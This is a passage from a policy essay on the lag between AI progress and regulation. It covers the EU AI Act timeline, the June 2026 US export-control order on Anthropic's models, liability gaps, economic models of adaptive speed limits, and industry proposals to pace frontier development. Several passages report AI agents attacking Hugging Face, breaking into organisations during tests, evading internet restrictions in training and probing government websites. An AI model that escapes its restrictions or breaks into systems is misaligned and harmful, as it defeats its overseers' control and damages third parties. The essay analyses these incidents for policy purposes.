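| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

Enforceable rules on general-purpose models came 63 months after the proposal. AI's time horizon would have grown about 900-fold in that time at the slower rate, a doubling every 196 days.

Some of that time was useful, because lawmakers settled the rules on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, it would have had a law in force sooner but would then have had to amend it. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the lag was 44 months. The later postponements are harder to defend. They came from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026 after the bodies writing technical standards had fallen behind. Firms gained time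 to prepare, but people treated unfairly by high-risk systems lost up to 16 months of protection.

Narrower laws can take effect much faster. A California senator introduced SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, in January 2025, and it was in force a year later. Californians had already spent 2024 arguing over the stricter SB 1047, though, so the work behind SB 53 took more than a year.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. *Priorities And Prospects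 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

Congress also slows its own response. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The UK government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

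Even after a law passes, an agency may take years to write the rules it requires. In 2022 Congress told the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect automatically if an agency is late. Congress took this approach to hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency fixed dates for treatment standards and barred companies from burying the untreated waste if the agency missed them. The agency issued the last main set of standards in May 1990, the month it was due. Two years later a federal court struck down parts of that set, so the agency had sacrificed some quality for speed.

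For AI, a default rule might bar the release of any model above a set capability until the agency publishes its tests. Companies would then have a strong reason to want the tests finished, but they might not have a strong reason to want good tests.

### A standing agency

A permanent expert agency could make and enforce decisions without waiting for Congress to act each time. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for one by comparing American technology policy to badly maintained software. Since the 1970s, Congress has responded to particular scandals with narrow laws. For example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Officials then stretch old laws to cover new products, and each patch makes the next one harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "regulatory debt" and want an agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection.

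Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that the industry regulate itself through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Industry staff would know the technology, and the body could change its rules quickly. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that an AI version would have no such laws to enforce and no agency supervising it.

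A new agency can take two years to begin enforcement. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and announced its first public enforcement action in July 2012. On the same schedule, an AI agency created in early 2027 would bring its first case in early 2029. It would speed up the response only to problems that arise after it has hired its staff, so reporting duties and emergency powers would still be needed until then.

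The agency would also be exposed to politics. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She wants the law to impose specific duties and deadlines, and the agency to have its own funding. Writing so much into the law would make the agency harder to capture but slower to adapt, unless Congress included adjustable clauses like those in the AI Act.

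### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government went from a first warning to a binding order in about a day, without any new law. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on a Tuesday. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. In three calls on Friday, officials urged Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to withdraw the model, and he argued that the weakness was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. that day, 12 June, the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

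The order relied on export controls, which usually govern goods such as weapons and advanced chips. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the department had sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

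The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of rule-making "presidential regulation". It occurs when a president relies on his own powers under a statute or the Constitution, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Meyer and Sitaraman criticise it as less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules, and Ramzanali and Lenhart apply their criticism to the June order.

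The facts support the criticism on all three counts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen only a demonstration that found minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had proof, but outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

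Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Policy had also changed direction twice within weeks. Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new models, then signed a slimmer one that explicitly barred compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The export controls followed, and critics said they amounted to licensing.

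The US government's restrictions also hurt other countries and companies. The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to cut off foreign users so abruptly had undermined its own programme for exporting American AI. OpenAI, which had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). By late June, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

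There is still a case for the order. If the danger had been as serious as officials believed, waiting for a statute would have been reckless. They also reversed the order within three weeks, far faster than Congress repeals a bad law. But a rule about foreign users leaves large gaps. It worked on Fable because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A company that could do so would have been free to keep serving Americans. The rule also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face if only Americans at OpenAI had been running them.

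Congress could let the government act just as quickly while removing some of the faults. A law might let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once, but end the order after 14 days unless the government published its reasons and persuaded a judge. On that timetable, the June order would have needed a judge's approval by 26 June. The government would sometimes have to show the judge secret evidence, and few judges know much about AI models. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Companies may still fight over the details, since officials will use a power more often if it has clear rules.

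### How much existing law already covers

AP describes lawmakers as moving incrementally to catch up with AI, and Kornbluh thinks the time left to control the technology is running out. Others reply that counting new AI laws exaggerates the delay, because much existing law already applies to AI. LawAI lists product liability, data protection and industry-specific rules among the laws that applied to AI before the AI Act did. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wants governments to regulate AI's harms in each sector, with independent testing, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

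A Canadian case shows that existing law can deal with harm from AI. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In February 2024, 15 months after the error, a tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$800 under ordinary law on careless statements, without needing a new AI law. Other companies could read the decision and check their own chatbots. If a company fixes a fault before release because it expects to be sued, liability can remove the lag altogether.

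But a lawsuit also needs a victim who knows about the harm and can prove it, as Moffatt could with a screenshot. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software may never learn that AI was involved, and nobody has a reason to sue over a near miss. Lawsuits are also of little use against a catastrophe, because they come after the event.

AI agents expose another gap in the law. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. When an agent breaks into a system while researching medical spending, nobody may have intended it to. Prosecutors could argue that the company was reckless to run the agent without stronger controls, but recklessness is not the same as an intention to break in. The system's owner could sue for negligence instead, but would have to prove what precautions a careful developer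 would have taken, and there is currently little agreement on that.

Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act would close this gap by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Companies would then have a reason to find break-ins early, since the damage usually grows the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, but also a reason to keep quiet about what they found. Such a law therefore needs to be paired with a reporting deadline, and the penalty for missing it must be larger than the damages a company could hope to avoid by staying silent.

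## Whether to slow AI development so that institutions can keep up

A government whose institutions respond too slowly to AI can also try to slow its development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares politics in the age of AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September 2026 Amodei wanted the AI industry to slow down, and polls found that most Americans did too.

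AI development would have to slow substantially for legislation to keep pace. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 23-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. To limit that growth to fourfold, developers would have to stretch the doubling time to nine months, less than half their current speed. A six-week halt by every developer would reduce the growth only to about 17-fold.

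### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, work out the best kind of rule for slowing a technology when nobody knows how dangerous it is. In their model, people learn about the danger as a company scales the technology up (learning by doing) and as time passes (learning by waiting). Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

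Suppose a company can deploy up to two units of a technology over two periods. Each unit yields 10 per period if the technology is good and −30 if it is bad. There is a 20% chance that it is bad, and deployment can't be undone. On average, a unit is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period.

| First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Two units | Two units | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| One unit, which reveals the truth | Two units if good, one if bad | 2 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 12 |
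| None, and time alone reveals the truth | Two units if good, none if bad | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| None, and only use reveals the truth | Two units, still without knowing | 2 × 2 = 4 |

A regulator should therefore set the first period's cap at zero if people can learn the truth just by waiting, and at one unit if they can learn it only through use. A pause in which nobody learns anything is worth 4, less than having no limit.

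Left alone, the company may deploy too fast. Suppose it bears only a third of any harm, so that it loses 10 instead of 30 from a unit of bad technology. It then expects 24 from deploying both units at once and 20 from starting with one, so it deploys both, although society would be better off if it started with one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged, and the company pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information.

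The main theorem is about the worst case for a regulator who doesn't know what the company has learned privately or how much it cares about harm to others. The cap guarantees society at least as good an expected result as the regulator would get by running the company herself. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that she doesn't. The guarantee holds because a company that is more willing to take risks than society goes slower than the cap only when it has a good reason. If its private tests put the chance of bad technology at 80%, the company in the example would expect to lose 6 per period on each unit and would deploy none, even though the cap allows one. But if the tests show that the technology is good, the company still has to stop at one unit, and society loses 10 in the first period.

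The other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her rule. Some taxes offer the same worst-case guarantee, but a company might speed up or stop early to influence what she does next, and she may lose her reason to enforce the rule once the technology has spread. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that offers this guarantee and that she would never have reason to replace, so she does not have to commit to it in advance.

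Both results depend on strong assumptions: there is one company and one regulator, deployment is irreversible, the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and nobody can exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

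### What the 2026 proposals would slow

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), whose title echoes that of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, which means making models act as people intend.

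*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur), companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. The law would also impose a 60-to-90-day ban on using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

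Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Gan summarises a proposal for the United States from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. It would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, restrict which model they use for research, and keep monthly risk below a ceiling. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

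| Proposal | What it would slow | By how much | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Growth in capabilities across the industry | He hopes for a year or two | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Amodei, November | The use of new models to build better ones | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if an agency decides | Government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators inside the companies |
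| Pachocki | Development beyond a common limit | Until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone | Not settled |
| AI Futures Project | Research that makes models more capable | Enough to stay below the risk ceiling | Somebody who can see how companies use their computing power |
| Sanders and Casar | All work on superintelligence | Permanently | Prosecutors and courts |

Amodei's waiting period would slow progress by much less than its length suggests. If a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as the old one did, a company that waits W days to use it loses about W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress. A 90-day wait sets the company back 15 days if the model makes research 20% faster, and 45 days if it doubles the speed of research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison fits the formula,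 since the wait slows a company little now but would slow it more if its models began to improve themselves quickly.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Lower values mean better predictions, and Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which abilities. He has not said where the limit should be. A developer can measure perplexity while training a model, before anyone uses it. But each company uses different data, so the figures are not comparable without a common test, and a developer can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing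 the figure from that training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

Those who want a halt think all of these limits are too weak. Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argued in response to an earlier essay by Amodei that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

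Amodei and these critics disagree mainly about whether careful work can make superhuman AI safe. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he is right, an extra year or two could be enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to choose such a system's goals, the extra time would only postpone the disaster, unless researchers happened to solve the problem before it ran out.

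### The pauses that took place

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the Hugging Face attack. The August entries below are based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the first September entry is based on Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| 2026 | Company | Circumstances | What stopped | For how long |
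|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a "Critical" cyber risk | Some training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former, until 28 August for the latter |
| August | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
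| September | OpenAI | An agent got around internet restrictions during training | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in safety tests | The model's planned release in October | No new date |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to Amodei | The initial training of its next model, and general releases of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training, from November to January |

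The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause in training to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

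Anthropic has given the fullest account of what it did with the time. It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and in November it was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it began replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders don't know how serious these issues were, so they can't tell how much safer Anthropic has become, but judging by the number, it had plenty to do.

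The documented time that OpenAI researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. The growth picked up after the company responded to the Hugging Face attack. Some of the increase came from new staff, so OpenAI did not necessarily shift an equal amount of effort away from making models more capable.

Companies kept releasing new models despite these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before it announced the delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian site Actualno. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

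Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one, but set it at 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a model makes research 20% faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays Anthropic's progress by just over two days. Amodei calls the company's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

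### Rivals and China

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes his reply to Amodei's September essay: "whoever wins AI wins". There is a serious argument for this position, because the danger depends on the fastest developer anywhere and an American law can slow only some developers. If China overtook the United States, the most powerful models would belong to a government that American inspectors could not visit and that might use them against other countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a single company, which leaves out this problem. If limiting the American company to one unit in the first period leads a foreign rival to deploy the second, the world has two units from the start. The expected total then falls from 12 back to 8, and the rival collects half of the benefits.

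Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. But the extra year or two he hopes for is at least as long as the whole lead. The United States could not slow down by that much and stay ahead unless China also slowed down or export controls on advanced chips held it back.

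Amodei wants both an agreement with China and strict export controls, and these aims may conflict. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep control of the technology in Washington. A Chinese official who believed this would be unlikely to agree to a slowdown. However, Mowshowitz, who wants far more restraint than Amodei does, agrees with him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has enough leeway to be careful.

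American companies also compete with each other. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took his staff through three industry proposals in October, and predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be hard to reach. Altman backs Pachocki's plan for common limits, but Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said that Meta had held back one of its own models over safety and security.

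Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but a company that does so alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased model from attacking Hugging Face.

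### Lost benefits

Slowing AI down also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this objection furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He sees building superintelligence as more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russell's Russian roulette, since everyone alive today will die of something. In his simplest calculation, people now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

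Developers may still have reason to wait, because waiting may make the technology safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% today, a year's delay is worthwhile on Bostrom's terms if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A year of good safety research might well do that. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

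Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay that reduced the risk by much less, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. The figure of 1,400 years is a guess about what superintelligence could do for medicine, and if it is far too high, so is his estimate of the risk that people should accept.

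### A pause in which nobody learns

In the two-period example, waiting was the worst choice when only use could reveal the truth. Amodei makes a similar point about the pause campaigners wanted in 2023. He says models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, so he supports slowing down now.

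Researchers may find ways to make a technology safer even if they learn nothing new about how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, as long as that change happens more slowly at a larger scale. In the example, suppose a period at zero lets researchers halve the chance that the technology is bad, from 20% to 10%, without revealing whether it is. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12 instead of 4, which equals the earlier value of starting with one unit.

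In Gan's model of a single AI company, slowing development makes the company safer only if safety research advances enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to risk. Gan divides the danger into **state risk**, which builds up each month that people use an AI model of a given capability, and **step risk**, which comes with each gain in capability. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

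Gan also finds that a company can reduce the risk without slowing down. In his main scenario, which draws on the AI Futures Project's figures, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. After 18 months it has AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

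The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period, so H falls by nearly half in both cases. Customers give up services worth about two months of what they would have received on average. Of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research, the best reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

This is a good argument for putting safety research before customers, but it depends on how a company uses its computing power. Gan cites one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of spending on computing went to something other than paying customers. In the model, it is better for such a company to take the extra computing power from capability research, which does slow development. Gan's probabilities are judgements, not measurements, and he assumes that extra safety research works.

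Governments would also have to use the time a slowdown gave them. A year's delay would let Congress pass a law, an agency hire testers and a court settle a dispute about the agency's powers, but only if each started immediately. Legislators could press the agency to act by setting a default rule, like the one on hazardous waste, that kept the slowdown in place until the agency had published its tests.

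### Promises nobody can check

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, so a legislator has reason to ask how anyone would know whether a company was keeping a new one. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, an idea he takes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees at Anthropic since mid-October. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would take similar evaluators. Embedded evaluators can see far more than an outsider who tests a finished model, but the company can withdraw their access unless a law protects it.

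Some promises are hard to check even from inside a company. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, but an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. A company could therefore respect a cap on training and still mislabel much of its other research. A rule about dates, such as a ban on starting a large training run before January, would be easier to check because such a run needs thousands of chips for weeks.

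The difficulty is greater between countries, because an American government would want proof that China was keeping its side of an agreement, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its AI companies. The two governments could begin with large training runs, which are the easiest to detect. Such an agreement would not cover small runs or improvements made after the initial training, and neither does the EU's compute threshold.

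### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to set the pace of development. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown could also preserve the leaders' position. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down.

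Whether the leading companies gain depends on the rule. A single cap on capability for all companies, such as Pachocki's, would hold back the most advanced company first and let the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period would also hold back the leaders, because it would apply to models that advance the frontier. A licence that cost every developer the same amount would favour the largest. Legislators could avoid this by exempting small models and charging for tests in proportion to revenue.

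Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei argues AI companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. These positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits, which counts against the suspicion that Amodei only wants to protect his company's lead. They do not address Le Pogam's point about officials. An agency that can stop a training run can also favour one company or punish another, so a judge would need to review its orders in the same way as an emergency order to withdraw a model.
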